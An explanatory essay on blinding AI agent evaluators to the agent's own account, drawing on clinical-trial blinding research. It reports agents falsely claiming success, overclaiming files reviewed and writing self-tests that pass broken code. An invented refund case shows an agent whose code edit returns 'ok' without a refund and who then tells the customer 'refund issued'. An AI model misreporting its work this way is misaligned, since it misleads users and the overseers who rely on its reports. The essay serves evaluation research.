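# Should AI evaluators be blinded to the agent's own account of its work?

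## What can an evaluator see, and what would blinding remove?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools. It works in steps, such as reading a file or web page or running a command, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. When the agent stops, an evaluator decides whether the work succeeded. The evaluator may be a person, a program or another language model, and it often reads the agent's own account of its work. An agent can fail without detecting the failure and then report success, so an evaluator that trusts the account may pass work that it would have rejected if it had seen only the result.

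The obvious remedy is to blind the evaluator by withholding information that could sway its verdict, as medical researchers do with the people who assess patients in clinical trials. Deciding what to withhold is harder with agents, because the record of a run mixes the agent's own prose with its actions, the output of other software and pieces of the finished work.

An agent's *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of what it observed, wrote and did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may finish by telling a customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

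### A refund that never happened

In an invented case, a customer of an online shop wants a refund for an order paid with a gift card. The shop's agent can look up orders, run the shop's refund function and edit the shop's code. It runs the refund function, which crashes because it looks for a card payment and this order has none. The agent edits the function and writes a test for the edit. The test passes, so the agent runs the function again, and this time it returns "ok". The agent tells the customer "refund issued" and stops, but the database shows no refund for the order.

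The edit explains why. Programmers usually read a change to code as a *diff*, a listing of the lines that the change adds and removes, with a plus sign before each added line:

```
  def refund(order):
+     # Refund gift-card orders to the customer's balance.
+     if order.paid_by_gift_card:
+         return "ok"
      amount = order.card_payment.amount
      database.add_refund(order.id, amount)
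      return "ok"
```

For gift-card orders the new lines end the function before it reaches the line that records a refund.

Almost all the evidence in this run suggests that the refund succeeded, and most of that evidence comes from the agent. One mistaken idea about the edit causes errors in both the agent's work and its private reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before acting. Reasoning can also be right when the action is wrong. In a web task from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), the agent's reasoning gave March 30 as the check-in date, but the agent then clicked March 31.

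Evaluators outside the company that built the model may be able to read only a summary of its reasoning, never the original text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the current Claude models omit it by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the raw reasoning stays hidden and a summary is available on request.

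Narration is the agent's running commentary between steps, such as "fixed the gift-card problem, retrying the refund". Some of it comes too early to be evidence of a result. A Claude model, for example, writes a progress update before the tool call that the update introduces. The final report, here "refund issued", comes after the last result, but the agent is still its only author. A failed run that ends with such a claim is a *false success*. OpenAI labels narration "commentary" and the final report "final_answer", so a developer can automatically hide one and keep the other.

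A tool call is an instruction that the agent sends to other software, in this case "run the refund function on this order". The surrounding software, not the agent, logs the call, so the log is good evidence that the agent tried but poor evidence that the attempt worked. The agent also influences what the log contains. As Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) point out in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, removing the narration still leaves a series of actions that the agent selected.

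Tool results can be uninformative, even though they look more trustworthy because other software produces them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline desk whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including those the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures of one cheap model, gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up in the wrong state without any tool error.

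Tool results can also be false. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) replaced tool results with wrong values of the right type and shape. The six models tested, none of them a current flagship, treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of those trials, compared with 91.3% when the tool returned an explicit error. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had changed nothing, so some of that 58.8% probably isn't detection. An evaluator that reads the trajectory sees the same plausible value the agent saw. Sometimes the value is missing and the model makes one up. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), when a tool reported success but withheld the value, models asserted one anyway at rates of up to 45.3%, compared with at most 1.2% when the tool reported the failure. The "ok" in the refund run is weaker evidence than an ordinary tool result, because the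 agent wrote the line that returned it.

### The diff and the tests

In a coding task, the product is the diff, which the shop will run and the evaluator has to judge. The diff also contains text meant only for people, such as the comment in its first added line, "Refund gift-card orders to the customer's balance", which is false and which the shop's computers ignore. Function and variable names also help explain the code to people, but deleting them would break the program. Agents usually attach a description to a proposed change as well. According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), this description tells human reviewers the intent and scope of the change, and can be inconsistent with the code. Together with the reasoning, the narration and the final report, comments and descriptions make up *the agent's account*, everything that the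 agent wrote about its own work.

Tests written by the agent are hard to classify, because a program runs them and the pass is a fact, but what the pass proves depends on what the agent thought to check. Suppose the test for the refund function checks only that it returns "ok" for a gift-card order. That test would pass even if the function did nothing but return "ok". *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that has agents write tests and then runs those tests on deliberately broken code, contains a similar real case. The whole body of a mail-handling function had been replaced with an instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4 tested a situation in which zero was the right answer, so its test could not distinguish the working function from the broken one.

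A pass on the agent's own tests can be weak evidence that its code is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports results from 449 repair tasks in which a separate system generated the tests. Of the code changes that passed those tests, 22% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (50 of 229) and 33% from GPT-4o (58 of 176) failed an evaluation that the repair system had not seen. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including some built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend software features in successive stages, and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so knowing that the agent's own tests passed would barely have helped an evaluator predict the hidden test results.

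The two results differ less than they appear to. Agents in *FeatureArc* build on their own earlier code, including its mistakes. The share of their passing self-tests that were misleading was 28.7% after a stage that had passed, similar to the rate in the repair tasks, and 75.5% after a stage that had failed. An agent's tests seem to be least reliable where it has already misunderstood something, which is where an evaluator most needs them.

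An agent does not necessarily write the tests it runs. In *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a command counts as a self-test if it runs the repository's tests after the agent has changed the code. People may have written those tests years earlier, in which case the agent chose only which tests to run and when.

The last kind of evidence is the *environment state*, the condition of the files, databases or services after the agent has stopped. The agent's actions shape it, but it contains a refund only if some action recorded one. When the work is wrong, the environment state is the evidence in the run least likely to be wrong too. Someone still has to look in the right place, however. Setia and colleagues describe a check for file theft that inspects only one destination and misses the stolen file when the agent writes it under a different name.

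### Who reads the evidence

An evaluator can judge just one part of an agent's work. Anthropic outlines a combination of three evaluators for a refund task much like the invented one. One program checks that the refund was processed and the ticket resolved, another searches the tool calls for an identity check, and a language model rates how clearly and sympathetically the agent dealt with the customer. Each evaluator has its own *information diet*, which is the evidence it receives and the order in which it receives it.

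An *LLM judge* is a language model that decides from the text and images it receives. It is often given everything available. For example, a judge prompt in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) directs the model to use screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning. A *state-checking verifier* uses read-only tools to inspect what the agent left behind. The verifier in *AJ-Bench* (2026) is similar but can also act in the live environment. Its instructions warn against relying solely on the text of the trajectory.

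*Outcome-only grading* means judging success from the product or the environment state, without the agent's account or its steps. Researchers also use "outcome" for the agent's last message. The "outcome judge" in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a study set at a simulated refund desk, is close to the reverse of outcome-only grading, because it reads the customer's request and the agent's final reply but never the end state. Given the invented run, it would have "refund issued" and nothing to check it against.

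### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

Suppose that the shop's agent handles 100 refunds, again invented, and that someone later establishes the truth about each.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund made | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Refund not made | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All runs | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The *judged success rate* is 66%, six points above the truth. The *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that the evaluator passes, 12 of 40 or 30%. *Recall* is the share of truly successful runs that it passes, 54 of 60 or 90%. (In studies of harm detection, recall is the share of real harms that the evaluator finds, and Mohammadi likewise uses it for the share of planted faults that a judge flags.) If *s* is the true success rate, then

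judged success rate = recall × *s* + false positive rate × (1 − *s*).

The gap therefore depends on the agent as well as the evaluator. If the same evaluator judges an agent that makes only 10 refunds in 100 runs, it passes 9 good runs and 27 bad ones, so the judged success rate is 36% when the actual rate is 10%.

Blinding can change both error rates. Suppose it cuts the number of wrongly passed refunds from 12 to 4, but the evaluator now rejects 16 good refunds instead of 6 because it can't see the agent's explanation of an unusual route. The false positive rate falls to 10%, recall falls to 73%, and the judged success rate of 48% is further from the true rate than before. A lower false positive rate does not prove that blinding helped, since an evaluator that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.

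Some of these verdicts become benchmark scores, which can change a lot when the grading changes, with few or no other changes. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic dealt with faulty grading and unclear tasks and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up. Other verdicts become rewards in training, where an agent that passes because of a reassuring report is trained to write more reports like it. Verdicts also determine whether the work is accepted. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a service in which a language model grades the agent's product against a written list of criteria. If the product falls short, the agent revises it, by default for up to three rounds, and if the grader passes it, the agent stops. Anthropic promotes the service by saying that no person has to review each attempt.

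### Four meanings of blinding

Hiding the agent's identity is closest to blinding in medicine. The evaluator is not told which model did the work or which arm of an experiment the run belongs to. Kraishan had a judge decide whether agents had noticed a fault without telling it whether there was one. This guards against favoritism and expectations about the result. It does not protect against a false claim such as "refund issued", which is just as persuasive from an anonymous agent.

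The commercial service described above already hides the agent's reasoning from the grader. The grader works in a separate context window, starting from its own text rather than the agent's. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this means it "isn't influenced by the agent's reasoning". On the refund run, a grader blinded in this way could still read the comment in the diff and the message to the customer.

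To hide the agent's claims, a developer has to remove those as well as the narration and any description of the change. An LLM judge would then have only the bare code, the passing test and the "ok", and might or might not spot the early return. In some tasks the claims can't be removed, because they are the product. In a worked example from Anthropic, one agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging electric cars. The grader reads every claim but, rather than trusting any of them, fetches every web page that the brief cites and searches it for the quoted words.

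The strictest blinding also hides the agent's actions. Setia and colleagues built a verifier that gets read-only access to the environment and no trajectory. Their software withholds the trajectory, so the blinding doesn't depend on the verifier obeying an instruction to ignore it. Such a verifier would find no refund in the shop's database and fail the run. But it would pass an agent that skipped a required eligibility check, one of the faults Mohammadi planted, and still refunded the right amount, because at full price the refund and the reply are the same as in a correct run.

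## What happened in clinical trials when assessors were not blinded?

In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, two neurologists examined each patient at every assessment, one who knew which treatment the patient was receiving and one who did not. Some patients took the immune-suppressing drug cyclophosphamide with a steroid. Others took both drugs plus weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood. A control group had a sham exchange and placebo medicines. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001, a reprint of a 1994 paper) reported that the blinded neurologists' scores showed no advantage over placebo for either treatment, while the unblinded neurologists' scores showed a benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months. If the trial's organizers had relied on the unblinded scores, they would have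 reported that plasma exchange worked.

Researchers can hide which treatment a patient is getting from the patient, from the doctors and nurses, or from the *outcome assessor*, who judges how the patient is doing. Patients who know they are getting the real drug may report feeling better, and clinicians who know may give one group extra care. Assessors who know may see what they hope or expect to see (*observer bias*). In the multiple sclerosis trial, patients who had correctly guessed their treatment did no better or worse than the rest, so the gap more likely came from the neurologists knowing who got which treatment.

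The assessor's job in a clinical trial most resembles an AI evaluator's, so this section focuses on blinding assessors. Researchers have not always managed to separate its effect from that of blinding other people in the trial, because many studies sort trials by the label "double-blind", which different authors apply to different combinations of people.

### Two verdicts on the same patient

In the multiple sclerosis trial, the unblinded neurologists favored only one of the two treatments. To find out what usually happens, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues searched for every randomized trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed (*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, 2012). Only six trials had published both sets of judgments in a usable form. After writing to researchers and searching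 the US drug regulator's files, the team had data from 21 trials with 4,391 patients.

Their measure of bias takes some unpacking. The *odds* of failure in a group are the number of patients who fail divided by the number who don't. An *odds ratio* divides the treated group's odds by the control group's, so a figure below 1 favors the treatment. Each trial had two odds ratios, one from each set of assessors, and the team divided one by the other:

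ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

Across the 21 trials the ratio averaged 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that the data leave plausible) of 0.43 to 0.96. For example, if a treatment did nothing, blinded assessors might count 50 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls. If unblinded assessors agreed about the controls but counted only 39 failures among the treated patients, the ratio would be 0.64, and the useless treatment would appear to prevent about a fifth of failures.

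In the trials, unblinded assessors were lenient with control and treated groups alike, but more so with the treated groups. They recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups (563 against 686) and 35% fewer in the treated groups (421 against 649). This difference distorts the relative risk, which would be unchanged if assessors missed the same share of failures in both groups.

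In a typical trial, changing the verdict on only two or three patients (about 3% of those assessed) would have removed the bias. In the 12 trials where the team could compare verdicts patient by patient, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. They disagreed more often about treated patients (a median of 28%) than about controls (16%). The bias was also smaller in those 12 trials than across all 21, with a ratio of 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94). The multiple sclerosis trial was among the 21, and its ratio on this yes-or-no measure was an unremarkable 0.81 (0.40 to 1.61). Reclassifying two of its 140 patients would have erased the difference.

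Individual ratios also varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more favorable to the new treatment than the blinded ones. One extreme ratio came from a trial comparing a new pill for an eye infection with the older, intravenous form of the same drug. The unblinded assessors in that trial favored the intravenous form, presumably because they trusted it more. Hróbjartsson and colleagues concluded that nobody can safely predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a given trial, and advised against using their average as a correction factor.

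Many trials score patients on a scale instead of recording only success or failure. For these trials, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) lists a difference in standardized means of −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06), found by the same research group. The difference is in standard deviations, which measure how widely patients' scores vary. If the standard deviation on a depression scale is 10 points, unblinded assessors add 2.3 points to the apparent benefit of the treatment.

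Other trials record how long patients go before an event such as a relapse. Their results are usually reported as a *hazard ratio*, which is the rate of the event among treated patients who have not yet had it, divided by the same rate among control patients. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014) estimated that hazard ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.73 times those from blinded assessors (0.57 to 0.93). With a bias of that size, a treatment with no effect would appear to cut the rate of relapse by 27%. Again there were exceptions in which the bias favored the control treatment.

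Researchers have since found more trials with both blinded and unblinded assessment, and the estimate has moved a little closer to 1. Across 43 trials with 7,055 patients, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) when yes-or-no and scale outcomes are combined.

### Comparisons between different trials

Few trials use two sets of assessors, so most research on blinding compares separate trials. Researchers start with meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials of similar treatments for the same condition. Within each meta-analysis, they check whether the unblinded trials report larger benefits than the blinded ones.

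Page and colleagues pooled the comparisons of this kind that concerned assessors. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), known as ROBES, used quality ratings that the trials had already received in medical reviews. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, examined the blinding of patients, care providers and assessors separately. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 earlier studies. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that the unblinded trials reported larger benefits.

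| Source | Whose blinding | Trials compared | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues | Assessors | Several earlier studies, pooled | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| Savović and colleagues | Patients, staff and assessors, rated together | 1,678 | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Trials labeled "double-blind" or not | Trials in 74 meta-analyses | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.13) |
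| Pitre and colleagues, unadjusted | Assessors | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues, adjusted for other trial features | Assessors | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |

MetaBLIND also found no average difference between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors. The reviews draw on overlapping sets of older studies, so their results are not independent, but the results give little support for an exaggeration of 36% in ordinary trials.

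The ROBES figure shows exaggeration, but it is hard to attribute to assessors because one rating covered everyone who might have been blinded. Savović and colleagues also found no consistent difference in exaggeration between subjective outcomes and death from any cause. An assessor has almost nothing to decide about a death, so if unblinded trials exaggerate effects on mortality as well, some of the exaggeration must have another cause, such as differences in care or generally weaker trials.

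Two studies, each limited to one field, examined assessor blinding separately from the blinding of other people and found little effect. Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, analyzed 540 dental trials. Treatment effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger when neither patients nor assessors were blinded. When the comparison concerned assessors alone, the difference was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 drug trials and found a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) for unblinded assessors, though blinding patients and care providers appeared to matter.

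### Why the two kinds of comparison disagree

When two assessors judge the same patient's wound, the patient, treatment and hospital are the same, but two trials of the same treatment can differ in many ways besides blinding. In ROBES, trials with a good rating for allocation concealment, which keeps doctors from steering chosen patients into a chosen group, had 2.9 times the odds of a good rating for blinding. Larger effects in unblinded trials may therefore result from careless randomization. Pitre and colleagues found a ratio of 0.82 before adjustment for such features, but the single study that adjusted for them had a ratio of 1.04. Confounding can also mask a real bias, so a ratio of 1 doesn't rule one out.

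Comparisons between trials also depend on published descriptions, which are often poor. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials from leading medical journals in which at least some of the people involved knew the treatment and someone had to assess the outcome. In 51% of these trials, the report did not state whether the assessors were blinded. ROBES counted trials rated unclear as unblinded in its main analysis. Some of them probably did blind their assessors, and counting them as unblinded would shrink any real difference between the two groups.

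The trials with two sets of assessors are atypical, which is a problem of its own. Of the 21 in the 2012 review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, and 17 had highly subjective outcomes. Researchers may be most willing to pay for a second set of assessors when they already suspect that the first will be biased. None of the trials was free of every confounder the reviewers had listed in advance. In some, for instance, blinded assessors could have worked from photographs while unblinded ones examined the wound itself. The reviewers found no clear sign that such differences had affected the result, but 21 trials is a small sample for detecting an effect of this kind.

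Even within-trial estimates depend on which trials are pooled. Pitre and colleagues combined three studies of this type, covering 83 trials, and got 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), a much smaller exaggeration than 36%. They rated their confidence in that figure as moderate and in both between-trial figures for assessors as low or very low.

Moustgaard and colleagues were similarly cautious about their own null result. They suggested that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that confounding and imprecision may have hidden its effect, and they recommended that trials keep using blinding. That seems right. The paired trials are good evidence that knowing which treatment a patient received can change an assessor's verdict, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens across medicine, where many outcomes leave less room for opinion and many assessors may have no strong preference.

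### Does the bias depend on the outcome?

In the 2012 review, trials with highly subjective outcomes had a ratio of 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95), while those with moderately subjective outcomes had a ratio of 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54). This is the pattern one would expect if knowing the treatment affects assessors more when they have to use more judgment, but the intervals overlap a great deal and the trend was not statistically significant. The review included no trials with clearly objective outcomes such as death, so it could not test the most important contrast, between subjective and objective outcomes.

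Page and colleagues considered several kinds of flaw in trial design together and judged that bias was greatest for subjective outcomes. *Compelling evidence from meta epidemiological studies*, a survey of this field of research, likewise concludes that unblinded assessors substantially inflate the effects on subjective outcomes. But ROBES found no consistent difference by type of outcome, and the study of drug harms had ratios of 0.99 for objective outcomes and 1.01 for subjective ones. It remains plausible that bias is greater for subjective outcomes, mainly because it is hard to see how an assessor's hopes could change whether a death is recorded, but the statistical support is weaker than people usually suggest.

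A record can be accurate and still depend on someone's opinion. Savović and colleagues therefore classed hospital admissions and cesarean deliveries as "semiobjective" outcomes. An admission may be recorded correctly, but it happened because a doctor decided to admit the patient. If that doctor knew which treatment the patient was receiving, any resulting bias was already in the decision, and a blinded clerk counting admissions would reproduce it.

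### When assessors can't be blinded

Researchers sometimes don't blind assessors, or don't report doing so, even when blinding is easy. Kahan, Rehal and Cro examined 125 trials from 2010 and found reports of blinded assessors in 26%. The share was 71% where the assessor had no other role in the patient's care and 24% where the assessor was a clinician or other caregiver. Practice has probably improved since then, at least in places. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 recent trials from leading psychiatry journals and found blinded assessors in 44, including all 18 that relied solely on an assessor's ratings for the main result.

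Keeping those assessors blinded is difficult because a patient may mention an idea that could only have come from therapy. In some of the trials, researchers asked patients not to reveal their treatment, housed assessors and therapists in different places, and replaced assessors who found out a patient's treatment. In two, they recorded the interviews so that a new assessor could rate them after someone had removed the passages that revealed the treatment. In several, they also asked assessors to guess each patient's treatment, to check whether the assessors had stayed blinded. These guesses are hard to interpret because an assessor who sees a patient improving may guess that the patient had the new therapy. If the therapy works, that guess will often be right even if nothing revealed the treatment to the assessor.

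In other trials everyone near the patient has to know the treatment. These trials usually have an independent committee read the case file and decide whether, say, a heart attack occurred. Specialists elsewhere can also assess scans or photographs, which is called central review. These methods protect the result only if the material sent to the specialists is free of bias. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a committee that judges side effects from a description written by an unblinded researcher. The researcher may play a symptom up or down according to the treatment, and this will bias the committee's decision even though the committee never learns which treatment the patient had.

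Hróbjartsson and colleagues left trials with adjudication committees out of their 2012 review, because committee members often know the original unblinded verdict or receive only the cases that a local doctor has already flagged as events. A committee that sees only flagged cases can reject a false alarm but can't find a heart attack that the local doctor missed. The reviewers mention a study of 10 large cardiovascular trials in which blinded adjudication had little impact. This may be partly because committees couldn't find missed events, or the local doctors may have been right.

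When blinding assessors is difficult, a trial can sometimes choose an outcome that requires less judgment instead. TRIGGER, a British trial, compared two blood transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Each hospital followed one policy for all its patients, so every doctor there knew the treatment. Doctors normally identify further bleeding partly from symptoms, such as vomiting blood, or from a sudden drop in hemoglobin. TRIGGER counted a case only if an internal examination, surgery or imaging showed active bleeding. This definition left unblinded doctors with little to interpret, but it missed a few patients who were too ill for the examination.

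TAPPS, another British trial, compared two ways of treating fluid around the lungs in cancer patients. The outcome was whether the patient had to have the fluid drained again, which was partly the doctor's own decision. If an X-ray showed fluid in at least a third of the space around the lung, the unblinded doctor could decide alone to drain it. Below that level, where the need for drainage was more doubtful, the doctor had to agree with a second clinician who didn't know which treatment the patient had received, and a blinded chief investigator settled any disagreement.

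Kahan and colleagues thought the benefits of the changes far outweighed the drawbacks in both trials. They may well be right, but they did not report the results under the usual definitions, so their paper cannot show how much bias the changes removed.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The paired design can be used almost unchanged to test AI evaluators. Researchers can give an LLM judge the same run twice, once with the agent's account and once without, and compare the verdicts. This costs less than hiring a second neurologist, and the judge can start each time with no memory of the other reading. Comparing two different benchmarks, one whose judges read the account and one whose judges don't, would bring back the confounding that makes the between-trial studies so hard to interpret.

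In the paired trials, the blinded and unblinded doctors agreed on most patients, but a few disagreements in the same direction were enough to change a trial's estimate. An agent's account could likewise affect an evaluation even if judges with and without it agree on most runs. A developer comparing the two judges should therefore check whether their disagreements are mostly failed runs that only the judge with the account passed.

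Kahan and colleagues' warning about committees applies directly to a judge that doesn't know which agent it is grading but still reads the agent's claim "refund issued", because that judge is like a committee reading an unblinded researcher's summary. An evaluator can adapt TRIGGER's solution by asking a narrower question. "Does the database contain a refund for this order?" leaves much less room for persuasion than "Did the agent resolve the customer's problem?", though it may miss some good work, just as TRIGGER missed some bleeding.

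The size of the effect in clinical trials does not carry over to LLM judges. Hróbjartsson and colleagues attribute observer bias to the observers' predispositions, which vary unpredictably even among doctors. An LLM judge has no professional stake in a treatment such as plasma exchange. It may have other weaknesses, such as accepting a confident explanation too readily, but only experiments on LLM judges can measure those. Agent evaluations also usually lack a control group. A trial can still compare treatments fairly when an assessor is equally lenient with everyone, but the same leniency inflates an agent's judged success rate.

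Clinical trials differ most from AI evaluation in what blinding takes away from the assessor. In a trial, a random procedure decides which treatment a patient gets, and once an assessor has examined the wound, knowing the treatment adds nothing to what the assessor can see of whether it has healed. An assessor who used the allocation to interpret a blurry photograph, on the grounds that a treated wound is more likely to have healed, would be assuming that the treatment works, which is what the trial is supposed to test. Hiding the allocation therefore removes almost nothing that a medical assessor could properly use.

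Hiding an agent's account can deprive the evaluator of important facts that it would struggle to find alone, because the agent wrote the account after reading the files and receiving the error messages. If a shop's agent correctly refunds a gift-card order to the customer's store balance, an evaluator that hasn't read the agent's report of this might search the card payments, find no refund and wrongly fail the run. Agents also sometimes admit in their accounts that a step failed, which is among the most useful things an evaluator could read.

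A patient's own report is a closer medical parallel to an agent's account of its work than treatment allocation is. People in a trial of talking therapy generally know which therapy they had, and they may want it to have worked. Even so, 26 of the 52 trials that O'Keeffe reviewed took their main result from questionnaires patients filled in about themselves. For low mood or poor sleep, researchers have few better sources than the patient. An evaluator can often check an agent's work directly, so it has less need to rely on the agent's account, and the weight that account deserves depends on how often it is wrong.

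## How often is an agent's account wrong, and how much should a claim of success count?

When simulated customer-service agents fail at an airline or retail task, almost half the time they tell the customer that the job is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analyzed 9,876 runs by eight families of models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which one program plays a customer and the agent tries to help. After each run, the benchmark compares the final records with those a correct run would have produced, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The agents failed 1,730 of the runs.

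Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. In a false success, the message contains a phrase claiming success, such as "has been processed", and no admission of trouble. In an honest failure, the message contains an admission of trouble, such as the agent saying it is unable to do something or handing the customer over to a human, and no claim of success. Advani called a failure ambiguous if the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who read 200 of the false successes and honest failures agreed with the label on 91.5% of them.

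| Setting | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail settings but only 3% in telecom. The most likely reason is that the simulated customer in telecom can check whether a fix has worked, and an agent that has just been told "I still have no signal" is unlikely to claim it fixed the problem. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, so nobody contradicts it when it falsely claims to have issued a refund.

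Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since tau2-bench has only one setting of this kind and it produced just 15 false successes. The search phrases also suit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs, so they may have missed some false claims in telecom. But most missed claims would have been put in the ambiguous group, which was no larger in telecom than elsewhere.

The model matters about as much as the setting. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. All of these models have since been superseded, so the range is more useful than any one figure. Advani found that the Qwen model, which reasons at length before it answers, tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

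### Coding agents' reports

Estimates of how often coding agents' accounts are wrong range from under 2% to more than a third, mostly because researchers count different things. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from real coding sessions with logs of the agents' actions. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support.

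They also classified 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In two cases, the tests or health check were real but the agent still overstated the result. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user was waiting for still showed conflicts. Another reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one.

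A report can be wrong about work that went well, however, so the 37% is not a rate of false success. One agent, for example, created four to-do files, then reported 14 pending items when there were 10.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* reports a far lower figure, with descriptions that clearly failed to match the code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also read 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong, and the most common fault (45.4%) was claiming a change that the code did not contain. But the 1.7% comes from an automatic score based on clues such as whether the description mentions tests when no test file has changed. The score caught 55% of the clear mismatches that the researchers found when they read 600 pull requests themselves. It could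 easily miss a description that names the right files but misstates what the new code does.

The same goes for the reassuring result in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which found that agents' descriptions resemble their code changes slightly more closely than humans' descriptions resemble theirs. Resemblance is a poor test of whether a description is true. In the invented refund case, the false comment "Refund gift-card orders to the customer's balance" shares many words with the code that fails to refund them. Yang and colleagues' figure seems the better guide, because people checked individual claims against the log.

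Agents also misreport how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and checked the logs to see which files each model had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%.

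Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 73.6% for Claude Fable 5, but in another 65.9% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Reviews containing false claims missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, while reviews that touched every file missed 32.4%. These rates apply to demanding work, since the team used large collections of files after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior.

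AI companies have begun to track the problem in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the agents it delegates work to, without verifying them.

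### The weight of a claim

None of these rates is enough to tell an evaluator how far to trust a claim of success. An agent that falsely claims success in half its failures might claim it in nearly all its successes or in only half of them, and in the second case the claim is worthless. What matters is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(claim given success) ÷ P(claim given failure)

To get the odds of success after reading the claim, the evaluator multiplies the odds before reading it by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

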